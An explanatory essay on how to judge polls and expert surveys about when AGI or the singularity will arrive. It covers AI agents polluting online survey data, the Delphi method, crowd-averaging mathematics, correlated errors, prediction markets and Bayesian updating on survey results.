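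Two later preprints tried to measure how common the agents are, and they give very different impressions. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which Prolific funded, covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It flagged 11–16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform, and even the flagged answers looked more like those of old-fashioned bots than of language models. In a trial, Prolific's detector caught all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outsiders test the detector.

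*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that the share of participants who failed its AI tests ranged from 6% to 41% across seven platforms. The researchers also tested people in person, and 2.4% of them failed. If real people online fail at the same rate and the tests catch every agent, about 4% of respondents on the best platform and 40% on the worst were agents. The true figures could be lower, because people answering at home may be more careless than people with a researcher nearby. The two studies used different tests and participants, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but together they leave the amount of automation very uncertain.

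People also ask chatbots for help with surveys they are taking themselves. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports clear signs of this in up to 45% of submissions to some of its authors' own studies. One answer included "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". In a poll about AGI, voters who ask the same chatbot for a plausible year may all submit roughly the same one, so the poll would count one model's answer many times.

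None of these studies examined a poll about the singularity, so any figure for such polls is a guess. Most professional cheats should stay away because these polls don't pay. But an open poll with one question often has no attention checks and no lasting identities to examine, so a much cruder program than Westwood's could flood it with fake votes. The most likely culprit is someone who wants a particular headline. Organisers can make this harder, though not impossible, by requiring accounts, publishing the number of votes and checking when they arrived.

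### What people say when nobody knows their name

Anonymity can also make answers more honest. An employee who thinks their company's promised dates are absurd can say so without risking their job. A professor who expects AGI in five years can admit it without worrying about colleagues who find the idea embarrassing. If people with risky opinions won't answer under their own names, a named survey will miss them, which is another form of selection error.

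Mercer's study contains some indirect evidence that a wish for privacy isn't a sign of bad faith. Pew asked respondents for their names and addresses to match them to a voter database, and about half refused. Only 3% of those who refused answered "yes" to ten or more of 15 yes-or-no questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Almost nobody could honestly answer "yes" that often. Keeping only the respondents whom Pew could match made the data slightly worse, because it discarded many sincere people who wanted privacy and kept some bogus respondents whose details, possibly someone else's, produced a match.

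Anonymity can also protect commercial interests. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* names many of its 272 experts as co-authors but keeps their individual answers secret. The researchers acknowledge that some experts may work for organisations with a stake in AI, and write that secrecy and averaging limit the influence of such interests. Averaging does dilute any one person's answer, but secrecy might increase that influence, because an employee can favour their company without readers noticing. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study, and two of its staff joined the panel, according to the Australian trade publication IDM (2026). Two people in 272 can't have changed the averages much, but readers can't see how they answered.

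### The Delphi method

The 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s to avoid the problems of committee meetings. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) explains that panelists answer privately, and an organiser then shows them a summary of everyone's answers, ideally with reasons but without names. Panelists can revise their answers, usually over two or three rounds, and the average or median of the last round becomes the group's forecast.

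In a meeting, a junior researcher may hesitate to contradict a famous one, who may refuse to back down in public. Delphi panelists don't know whose arguments they are reading and can change their minds without embarrassment.

Rowe and Wright tallied the results of studies that compared Delphi with other group methods. Delphi was more accurate than averaging separate people's answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and level in two. It beat ordinary meetings in five studies, lost in one and tied in one. If the two methods in each comparison were equally good, chance would produce a result at least as favourable to Delphi as 12 to 2 less than 1% of the time, and one at least as favourable as 5 to 1 about 11% of the time.

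But the stronger result, from 12 studies, reflects the benefit of extra rounds and feedback rather than anonymity, because people who answer separately aren't under pressure from one another either. The comparison with meetings bears more directly on anonymity, but it rests on seven studies, and meetings differ from Delphi in several ways. A better test is a related method in which panelists talk openly before giving their final estimates in private. Some studies found this method better than Delphi, one found it worse, and most of the rest found no notable difference. Hiding names during the discussion therefore may not matter much, as long as people give their final answers alone.

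The evidence also applies less to AI experts than the tallies suggest. Many of the studies simplified the method and used students, sometimes asking them to estimate facts such as the diameter of Jupiter. In one experiment with computing staff and naval personnel, panels became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own field but less accurate on others.

Feedback can also do harm. Panelists who see only the group's average may drift towards it just because it is the average, and Delphi was meant to remove that pressure. Rowe and Wright found in their own experiment that people who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw averages, but their changes tended to improve accuracy. Opinions usually converge over the rounds either way, so a narrow range of final answers doesn't show that the panel is right.

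The 2026 study followed much of this advice. Its experts saw their peers' ratings and reasons over three rounds in late 2025. They rated 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if current practices continue. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

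The researchers describe these figures as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% threshold. Nobody can score the forecasts until the period ends. Delphi's good record elsewhere doesn't necessarily apply to them, because most of the experiments behind that record used questions whose answers the experimenters could check.

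### The fellows who said "more than 25 years"

In March 2016, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed a group whose expertise was beyond dispute. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent his anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows, an honour for people with long and important careers in the field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details. The survey quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows replied:

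| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results under the headline that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He reasoned that 25 years is "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and that the 92.5% who chose one of the last two answers therefore saw nothing to worry about.

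Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the 54 fellows, then objected in public. He had answered "more than 25 years" and was very worried. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied to Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review. They pointed out that the survey had no question about danger, and that people can reasonably worry about something more than 25 years away, as many do about climate change. Müller and Bostrom had asked about danger in their survey, and more than half of the most-cited AI researchers who replied had given at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad for humanity on balance or extremely bad.

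Dafoe was a research associate at FHI, the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, so he wasn't a neutral critic. But his objection doesn't depend on his affiliation. Readers can't tell from the date someone predicts whether that person is worried, as Russell's answer clearly shows.

Dafoe and Russell also wrote that the headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. They meant this as a jab, and it would have been a poor headline too, because the survey didn't let anyone answer "probably, but I'm not sure". A fellow who thought superintelligence was 60% likely would presumably have chosen a date rather than "never".

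Even as a forecast, "more than 25 years" is very vague, since it covers both 2042 and 2500. The median fellow chose it, so we know only that the median date was later than March 2041. That is compatible with AI Impacts' 2024 forecast of HLMI by 2042, although Etzioni presented his survey as a rebuttal of people who take such forecasts seriously.

Etzioni replied that claims about AI risk should rest on data, which he had tried to provide, and that he and his critics still disagreed on many details. He apologised only for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

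The survey's anonymity made the argument harder to settle. Russell could explain his own vote, but nobody knew which other fellows had chosen the same answer, so nobody could ask them what they meant. Etzioni could still have sent all 193 fellows a second survey, asking for the probability of superintelligence by several dates and, separately, how dangerous they thought it would be.

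## When averaging many guesses gives a better answer

A poll can be informative even when nobody can check any single voter, if the voters' mistakes cancel out in the average. This is the best argument for trusting a crowd, and averaging sometimes works very well. But it depends on conditions that guesses about livestock meet much better than guesses about AI do.

### Galton's ox

At a livestock show in Plymouth, visitors paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards, removed 13 that were defective or illegible, and ranked the other 787. He reported in *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) that the median guess was 1,207 pounds, less than 1% above the true weight of 1,198.

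The crowd's mean guess was even more accurate than its median. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's papers and found that he had copied two numbers wrongly. The median was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197. Galton had used the median on democratic grounds, because a majority of voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low. The mean, which he published only after a reader asked about it, was 1,197 pounds, the ox's exact weight.

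It took some luck for the mean to match the weight exactly. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds, so the mean of 787 independent guesses would typically miss by 62 ÷ √787, or about 2 pounds. But the mean could come this close only because the crowd had almost no shared tendency to guess too high or too low.

Galton thought the entrants were about as well qualified to judge an ox as the average voter is to judge most political issues. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that the entrants were experts. Galton replied that 800 people were too many to be mostly experts, but admitted that he had no facts to test this. He suggested that future cards ask for the entrant's occupation. The organiser of the Effective Altruism Forum poll also regretted not collecting this kind of information about respondents.

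The entrants had paid to take part, could look at the ox, and wrote their guesses on separate cards. Some were butchers and farmers who had often judged an animal's weight by eye and then learned what it weighed. People who forecast the date of a singularity have had no such feedback on their guesses.

### What the average guarantees

Part of the case for averaging is a matter of arithmetic and holds for any set of guesses:

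(average guess − truth)² = average of (guess − truth)² − variance of the guesses

The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean. If three people guess 2030, 2040 and 2080 for an event that happens in 2060, their average guess is 2050:

| Guess | Squared error | Squared distance from 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 900 | 400 |
| 2040 | 400 | 100 |
| 2080 | 400 | 900 |
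| Average | 566.7 | 466.7 |

The identity gives 566.7 − 466.7 = 100, so the average of the guesses is wrong by √100, or 10 years, while every individual guess is wrong by at least 20 years.

Because a variance can't be negative, the squared error of the average is never larger than the average squared error of the individuals. But the average can still be far from the truth. If the event happens in 2120 instead, the squared error of the average for the same guesses is 5,366.7 − 466.7 = 4,900, so the average is wrong by 70 years.

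The identity also doesn't show that a wider spread of opinion makes the average more accurate. Guesses of 2049, 2050 and 2051 also average 2050, so their average would be just as wrong. The wider spread made the average look better relative to the individual guesses only because those guesses were further from the truth.

A few enormous guesses can make the mean less accurate than a typical guess. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked students in Zurich how many murders Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. The answer was 198, but the mean of the first guesses was 838 and the median was 170. Across all six questions, the mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess only 21.3% of the time. The identity still held, because the few enormous guesses also raised the average squared error of the individual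 guesses.

Guesses about AI have the same lopsided shape. If five people expect AGI in 5, 10, 15, 20 and 500 years, the mean is 110 years and the median is 15. At least half of the respondents are guaranteed to be no closer to the truth than the median is. If the event comes later than the median, for instance, everyone who guessed the median or earlier is at least as wrong. Like the guarantee for the mean, this holds even when every guess is decades off.

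### When a majority is right

For questions about whether something will happen, the classic argument comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. In 1785 he showed that if voters choose independently between two answers, and each is more likely than not to be right, a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority of a group of 101 has about an 84% chance of being right. That chance approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

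The theorem also implies that adding voters makes a majority less reliable when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter is right 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost never is. So before trusting a large majority, we need some reason to think its members do better than a coin toss on that particular question.

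Independence is just as hard to secure. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but their votes will still be correlated if they rely on the same evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Suppose the evidence points to the right answer on two thirds of questions, and each voter is right 65% of the time on those. On the other third it is misleading, and each voter is right 35% of the time. Each voter is right 55% of the time overall, but a majority of 101 voters is right on only about 67% of questions, instead of the 84% expected if their votes were independent. Adding a million voters would not help.

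The 2022 tournament's question about Olympiad gold was probably one where averaging misleads. In a yes-or-no vote, most of the experts would presumably have wrongly voted no, and recruiting ten times as many similar experts would only have made that answer look better supported.

Unlike a probability forecast, a yes-or-no vote also doesn't record how likely each person thinks an outcome is. If 100 experts each give AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040, they will vote unanimously that it won't, even though they all see a substantial chance that it will.

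### Errors that people share

The same problem limits averages of dates. Let *σ* be the typical size of one person's error, *n* the number of people, and *r* the correlation between any two people's errors. A positive *r* means that when one person's date is too early, other people's dates tend to be too early as well. The typical error of the average is

*σ* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

If individuals typically miss by 20 years, the result depends far more on the correlation than on the size of the crowd:

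| People averaged | Typical error if *r* = 0 | Typical error if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 20 years |
| 5 | 8.9 years | 13.3 years |
| 10 | 6.3 years | 12.2 years |
| 100 | 2.0 years | 11.1 years |
| 1,000 | 0.6 years | 11.0 years |

With a correlation of 0.3, the average of an unlimited crowd is no better than that of about three independent people. Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) works out such limits in general and finds them "remarkably low". Averaging still cuts the error nearly in half, but most of that gain comes from the first five people. A reader faced with several conflicting expert forecasts would usually do better to average them than to pick one, and would gain very little from hundreds more.

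Nobody can measure *r* for AGI dates before AGI arrives, so 0.3 is only an illustration. In other fields, researchers have measured something similar by asking experts questions with known answers. In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) recorded whether each expert's median estimate was above or below the true value, and calculated how strongly these results correlated between experts. The average correlation was 0.32 among five property investment managers and about 0.55 among eight experts in a study of dispersion and deposition for American and European authorities. On 10 of that study's 23 questions with known answers, all eight experts erred in the same direction. If the experts had erred independently, each equally likely to be too high or too low, this would have happened on fewer than one question in a hundred.

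Those two panels may not be typical. Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only about half of the panels they tested, which they thought might be less dependence than many people would expect. But the panels that passed generally had fewer questions with known answers, so the test may have missed some dependence there. (These correlations also ignore the size of the errors, so they don't translate exactly into the *r* of the formula.)

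Forecasters are likely to make similar errors about AI dates because they read the same news about new models, the same essays and scenarios, and the same charts of METR's time horizons. If those charts exaggerate how much useful work AI can do, they will mislead thousands of people at once.

A surprise that almost nobody foresaw also shifts all the forecasters' errors in the same direction, because an error is the gap between a guess and what happens. If AGI needs a discovery that takes another thirty years, most people who thought current methods were enough will have guessed too early, even if they reached that view independently. A war or a ban on large training runs would have the same effect. Adding respondents can't reduce this shared error, and people who think the date can't be forecast at all are in effect saying that it is enormous.

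A survey's results don't show the shared part of the error either, because it moves every answer in the same direction and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. With a typical error of 20 years and a correlation of 0.3, the individual part has a standard deviation of √0.7 × 20, or about 17 years. An organiser who surveyed 100 people at random would calculate a margin of error of about 3 years from that spread, but the average would typically be wrong by about 11 years. AI Impacts' confidence intervals also leave out the shared error. Random sampling would fix selection bias, but the shared error would remain even if everyone in the population replied.

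A less accurate forecaster can therefore improve a group's average. If two AI researchers each typically miss by 20 years and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, their average typically misses by 19 years. If an economist replaces one of them, and the economist typically misses by 25 years but makes errors unrelated to the remaining researcher's, the average typically misses by 16 years. This is a reason to include people from outside AI, as long as their views don't come from the same few sources.

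### When people see each other's answers

Lorenz and colleagues tested what happens when people in a crowd no longer guess independently. They put 144 students into groups of 12 and asked each group six questions about Swiss geography and crime. Students sat in separate cubicles, answered each question five times, and earned money for every answer within 40% of the truth. Between rounds, they saw either the group's average, everyone's individual answers, or only their own last answer.

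When students saw other people's answers, their own became more similar, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The truth also tended to fall nearer the edge of the group's range. Even so, the students became more confident. Nobody had argued with them or pressured them, and they earned nothing for agreeing with the group.

The identity implies that if the guesses become less spread out and their average is just as accurate as before, the individual guesses are closer to the truth on average. So it was reasonable for the students to look at each other's answers. The harm is to an outsider, such as a minister asking a committee for advice, who sees twelve similar answers and overestimates their reliability.

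Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) later found, in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, that social influence reliably improved a crowd's estimates in decentralised networks, where nobody has much more influence than anyone else. This can happen if the people who know most change their answers least, so that everyone else moves towards them.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, re-examined four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the one in Zurich. They found that groups whose first guesses were fairly symmetrical did better when influence was spread evenly, while groups with a few wildly high guesses did better when some members had extra influence. An extreme guess can badly distort a simple average, but few people make one, so a randomly chosen leader will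 probably have a more sensible guess and pull the average back.

Discussion of AI dates has a few very influential forecasters and a long tail of late guesses, so by this account the forecasters' influence could improve the crowd's mean. I doubt it helps much, because polls about AI usually publish medians, which don't depend on how extreme the late guesses are. The experiments also used questions that already had answers, and some participants presumably had a rough idea of them. If everyone starts out wrong in the same direction, influence only makes the answer look more settled, because the guesses gather more tightly around the wrong value, as *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes.

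### Platforms, selected crowds and markets

An open poll usually counts every vote equally. Other methods try to give more weight to people who know more, or to reward accurate answers.

| Method | Whose view counts most | Reward for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Open poll | Everyone equally, though some may vote twice | None |
| Forecasting platform | Often people who have updated recently, sometimes those with better records | Public scores, sometimes prizes |
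| Selected small crowd | Only people with good records | Usually reputation or payment |
| Prediction market | People who stake the most | Money, or play money |

On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, users give probabilities, which they can change at any time, and receive scores once the outcome is known. Users learn from their scores whether they are overconfident, and the organisers learn whose forecasts deserve more weight. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight in its combined forecast, so forecasts that users stop updating gradually lose influence. However, users can usually see the combined forecast, which exposes them to the kind of influence Lorenz and colleagues studied.

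Combining forecasts helps on questions that resolve soon, as the Forecasting Research Institute found in its 2022 tournament. But if organisers can identify the best forecasters, a handful of them may beat a large crowd. Suppose five selected people each typically miss by 15 years instead of 20, and their errors have the same correlation of 0.3. Their average will miss by about 10 years, which is better than an unlimited number of ordinary forecasters could do. If the five are similar enough to raise the correlation to 0.5, their average will miss by about 12 years and they will lose that advantage. If the selected people are no better than anyone else at this question, the average of five will miss by about 13 years, compared with 11 for a crowd of 100.

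That last possibility is a serious concern for forecasts of a singularity. Organisers have to select people by their record on short-range questions, and in the tournament that record had almost no relation to people's beliefs about the distant future. Selection may still help by keeping out careless and badly informed forecasters, but it can't show which of two careful people has the more accurate date for AGI.

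Prediction markets let people bet on future events. The simplest contract pays a dollar if an event happens by a certain date and nothing if it doesn't. If traders think the event is 60% likely and it will be decided next week, the price should be close to 60 cents. Someone with better information can profit by buying or selling, which moves the price. Large bets move it most, so people willing to bet heavily have the most influence. This improves the forecast if they are well informed, but makes it worse if they only have money and enthusiasm.

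The price is much harder to interpret when the answer is nineteen years away. Consider a contract that pays a dollar if a singularity happens by 2045, with the payment made at the end of that year. If traders think this is 50% likely and could earn 5% a year elsewhere, the contract is worth only

0.50 ÷ 1.05¹⁹ ≈ 20 cents

A reader who took the price as a probability would think the traders gave the event a 20% chance. Markets can reduce this problem by paying interest on traders' tied-up money, but traders still have to be willing to wait.

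Traders also gain little by correcting a wrong price. If the price is 40 cents and a trader is sure that the true chance is 50%, buying the contract and holding it to the end gives an expected return of about 1.2% a year, which might be less than a savings account pays. The trader also has to believe that the market will survive until 2045, that its judges will agree on whether a singularity has happened, and that dollars will still have value if it has.

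Feedback on a platform has the same weakness, because a score that arrives in 2045 can't help anyone improve their forecast in 2030, and many users will have left before it arrives. Organisers can ask about nearer milestones, such as next year's benchmark scores or AI companies' revenue, and reward accurate forecasts. This helps people get better at forecasting the milestones, but someone still has to judge what those milestones imply about a singularity.

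Another way to avoid the wait is to reward people for predicting what the crowd will think later. Market traders can already profit from this by buying a contract and selling it a year later, and a platform could score today's forecasts against next year's combined forecast. The rewards would come quickly, but they would go to people who are good at predicting opinion. While Metaculus's forecast date for AGI was moving closer by about four decades, a user scored this way could have done very well by noticing that other users were slow to change their minds, without having any idea when AGI would arrive.

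## How far a poll or survey should move your own estimate

Most people who read that a poll puts the singularity in 2038 already have some view, even a vague one. How far the poll should change that view depends on how much more likely the result would be if the singularity were near than if it were far off. If the voters would have given an early date either way, their answers are weak evidence of which is true.

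### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio is the first of those probabilities divided by the second. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Here is an invented example. Call the singularity "near" if it arrives by 2045 and "far" if it arrives later or never, and suppose a reader thinks the two equally likely. An open forum poll then reports a median date before 2040. The reader guesses that such a result had a 70% chance if the singularity is near and a 60% chance if it is far, because the forum attracts people who expect AI soon in any case. The ratio is 70 ÷ 60, or about 1.17, and the reader's belief in "near" rises from 50% to

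0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.6) ≈ 54%

A better source, whose result is twice as probable if the singularity is near, would raise it to 67%. Readers who start elsewhere end up elsewhere:

| Belief beforehand | After a ratio of 1.17 | After a ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 18% |
| 50% | 54% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% | 95% |

Nobody can measure the 70% and the 60%, so the reader has to estimate them, with a little help from history. For decades, many forecasters predicted human-level AI in about twenty years, and it didn't arrive, so early dates are clearly common even when the event is far off. If the reader lowers the 60% to 50%, the answer becomes 58% instead of 54%, which is still a small change.

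Some evidence deserves a much higher ratio. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal imagines someone who gives rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. This person expects the panel to call progress rapid 90% of the time if it was rapid and 20% of the time if it wasn't. The ratio is 90/20, or 4.5, so if the panel calls progress rapid in 2030, the person's estimate should rise from 23% to 57%. The panel's verdict is stronger evidence than a forum poll because the panelists will be judging events that have already happened rather than predicting them.

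### When the same people answer again

Suppose the forum in the invented example repeats its poll a month later and gets the same result. A reader who multiplies the odds by 1.17 again will reach 58%, and will reach 82% after ten such polls, even though the polls after the first added almost no new information.

The second poll adds little evidence about when the singularity will come. Once the reader knows from the first poll that this forum gives early dates, a repeat of the result is nearly certain whether the singularity is near or far. With a 95% chance of a repeat if it is near and 94% if it is far, the ratio is about 1.01, and the reader's belief that it is near moves from 53.8% to 54.1%. The repeat is evidence about the forum, since it helps to show that a handful of unusual voters didn't produce the first result.

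Polls on two websites with mostly the same users overlap in the same way. A news article about a poll the reader has already seen also overlaps with that poll.

### Opinions, trends and probabilities

A poll can show what its respondents think if they understood the question, but even experts may not. The LEAP question about slow, moderate and rapid progress was three and a half pages long, and titotal reports that one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted answering a different question from the one asked.

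Polls are also good at showing how opinion changes, if the organisers keep the wording and the audience the same. In 2022, Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, put the chance of AGI within twenty years at 32%. In January 2026, eight of its forecasters put the chance of AGI by 2041 at 50%. Both figures come from Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity*, a compilation of forecasts published by the technology research firm AIMultiple. But 80,000 Hours found that the Metaculus date for a 50% chance of AGI moved later, from 2031 to 2033, in the year to February 2026.

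The compilation's own chart is less trustworthy as a record of changing opinion. AIMultiple averages whatever surveys appeared each year, although they asked different people about different events. A fall in the line might mean that researchers had changed their minds, or that later surveys used an easier definition of AGI.

A poll is a poor measure of how likely the event is. Dilmegani writes that AGI is inevitable "according to most AI experts", but experts can expect something without thinking it certain. In one of the surveys he lists, 45% of 32 experts gave a date before 2060, 34% gave a later one, and 21% said never. So 79% gave a date. Suppose that each of them thought AGI was 60% likely and that the others gave it 10%. The group's average probability would then be

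0.79 × 60% + 0.21 × 10% ≈ 50%

That is well below 79%, and nobody in the group would consider AGI inevitable.

### What to do with an expert survey

One view is that large surveys such as those by Grace and colleagues are the best available summary of informed opinion, and that they are mainly useful for ruling out false certainty. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an aeroplane that 30% of experts say will explode and 70% say won't. A passenger shouldn't treat their disagreement as a reason to board. The passenger can conclude that the risk is too high to ignore without believing that it is exactly 30%.

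On this view, people should stop dismissing AGI as science fiction. But anyone who is sure that bigger models will produce AGI by 2028 should be less confident too. In a 2025 AAAI survey, which Dilmegani also lists, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it.

Suppose a sceptic gives high-level machine intelligence a 2% chance by 2042, the year in which AI Impacts' latest combined forecast reaches 50%. Treating the survey as evidence that doubles the odds (a likelihood ratio of 2) raises the sceptic's estimate to about 4%. Averaging the two forecasts raises it to 26%. Using the ratio makes sense for people who have good reasons for their starting estimate, but averaging makes more sense for those who suspect theirs was only a hunch. Most people outside the field are probably in the second group, so a survey should move them more than a small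 likelihood ratio would suggest.

Critics reply that the surveys are too unstable to rely on this heavily. The combined forecast from the 2023 survey was a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047. Yet the median respondent gave AI only a 10% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2043, according to 80,000 Hours. AI research is one of the tasks, and differences in how AI Impacts combined the answers seem unlikely to explain so large a gap. Respondents in 2022 also expected that AI wouldn't be able to write simple Python code until about 2027. Respondents in 2023 said 2025, although AI could arguably already do it when they answered.

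The critics want readers to look directly at trends in measures such as the computing power used in training, and to weigh the arguments about what AI still lacks. 80,000 Hours prefers this approach, though it still gives some weight to every group of forecasters.

This is good advice for someone with a few weeks to spare, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued publicly that AGI is decades away. Both know the trends well. Forecasters with early and late dates did about equally well on the questions for 2025, so the scores don't favor either camp. A reader with only an evening will mostly end up choosing one analyst to believe, and so relying on a single opinion.

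A third group concludes that the surveys mainly show how wide the range of plausible dates is. Samotsvety's January 2026 forecast, for example, gives a 10% chance of AGI during 2026 but does not reach 90% until 2164. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to build scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on its probability. They also want governments to decide in advance which events would make them reconsider, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

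An ordinary reader can do something similar by avoiding plans that only work if one date is right. A student might choose a degree that would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2060. But preparing for everything is expensive, and a range alone isn't enough to work out how much to spend on each part of it. To decide whether to pay for a large retraining programme now, a government needs at least a rough probability that workers will need it soon. That probability has to come from forecasts or arguments, so planning for a range can't fully replace the other two approaches.

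Conditional forecasts are especially helpful here because they show how much a future event should change people's estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters gave the probability that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. If that 18% belongs to the superforecasters, as seems likely, their odds rose by a factor of about 2.5. A reader who trusts them could raise their own odds by roughly the same factor if AI reaches that milestone.

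### The singularity in six months

In September 2025 a news article reported that the singularity might come within six months, based on a compilation of thousands of predictions. The compilation was an earlier version of AIMultiple's page *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, in which Dilmegani claimed to have analysed 8,590 predictions.

The total is weaker evidence than its size suggests. It combines 5,288 survey respondents, 3,290 participants in four Metaculus questions and 12 well-known individuals. Someone who answered all four Metaculus questions would count four times. The page also lists 550 participants for Müller and Bostrom's survey, but that is about how many people were invited, and only 170 replied.

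Almost none of these people predicted a singularity by 2026. Dilmegani found that in most of the surveys, the year by which respondents gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving fell between 2040 and 2061. Elon Musk is listed as predicting AI smarter than the smartest human for 2026, and Metaculus users had once predicted a "weakly general" system for the same year. Only Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is listed as predicting the singularity itself for 2026.

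Amodei hadn't predicted that either. The likely source is his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he wrote that "powerful AI" could come "as early as 2026" but might take much longer. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. He used the word "Singularity" for the idea that such a system would transform the world within seconds or days, and rejected that idea as a false extreme because experiments and building hardware take time.

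The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* reported his caveat and noted that Anthropic was looking for investors at the time. Readers may reasonably discount his optimism for that reason, but his commercial interest doesn't explain the later headline. AIMultiple's list presented his early possibility for powerful AI as a date for the singularity, and the news article then turned that date into a six-month countdown, although the list doesn't mention six months.

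Another date changed in a similar way. AIMultiple gave 2040 as the result of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, although the published figure is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. The 2040 figure may have come from the half of the respondents who were given fixed probabilities, since their answers did reach 50% in that year. In *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026*, Live Science then reported that the survey suggested AGI "by 2040 at the latest", which turned a year with even odds into a deadline.

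The list also has a 2040 entry for Patrick Winston, who once directed MIT's AI laboratory. A reader pointed out in the comments that Winston had been joking. Winston had just observed that people had been saying twenty years for half a century, and then said he would answer twenty years "with a knife at my throat". Dilmegani thanked the reader and reworded the entry but kept the date.

The six months from September 2025 ended in March 2026. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI might be one to two years away (Fortune, 2026). By November 2026, AIMultiple had corrected the date 2040 to 2047, moved Amodei's forecast to 2027 and raised its count to 10,000 predictions, and it still treated the singularity as a future event.

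Even in September 2025, the article should hardly have changed anyone's estimate. Suppose each prominent person in a list has a 10% chance of naming a date within the next two years, however far away the singularity really is. In a list of 12 independent people, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%, and with 50 people it is above 99%. A journalist who looks for the earliest date in a long enough list will therefore nearly always find an alarming one, so the likelihood ratio of the resulting headline is close to 1. Amodei's opinion may deserve a higher ratio because he sees new systems before the public does, but anyone who had read his essay had already taken it into account.

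### Questions to ask about a poll or survey

- What event did people give a date for, and did they all mean the same thing by it?
- Is the published number a year, a probability or a share of the respondents? If it is a year, does it assume that the event will happen?
- Who could answer, how many did, and was "never" an option?
- Does the headline use the middle of the answers or the earliest one?
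- How likely would the same result be if the event were fifty years away?
- Have you already counted these people's opinions, or the news they were reacting to?
- If you changed your estimate by as much as the result deserves, what would you do differently?
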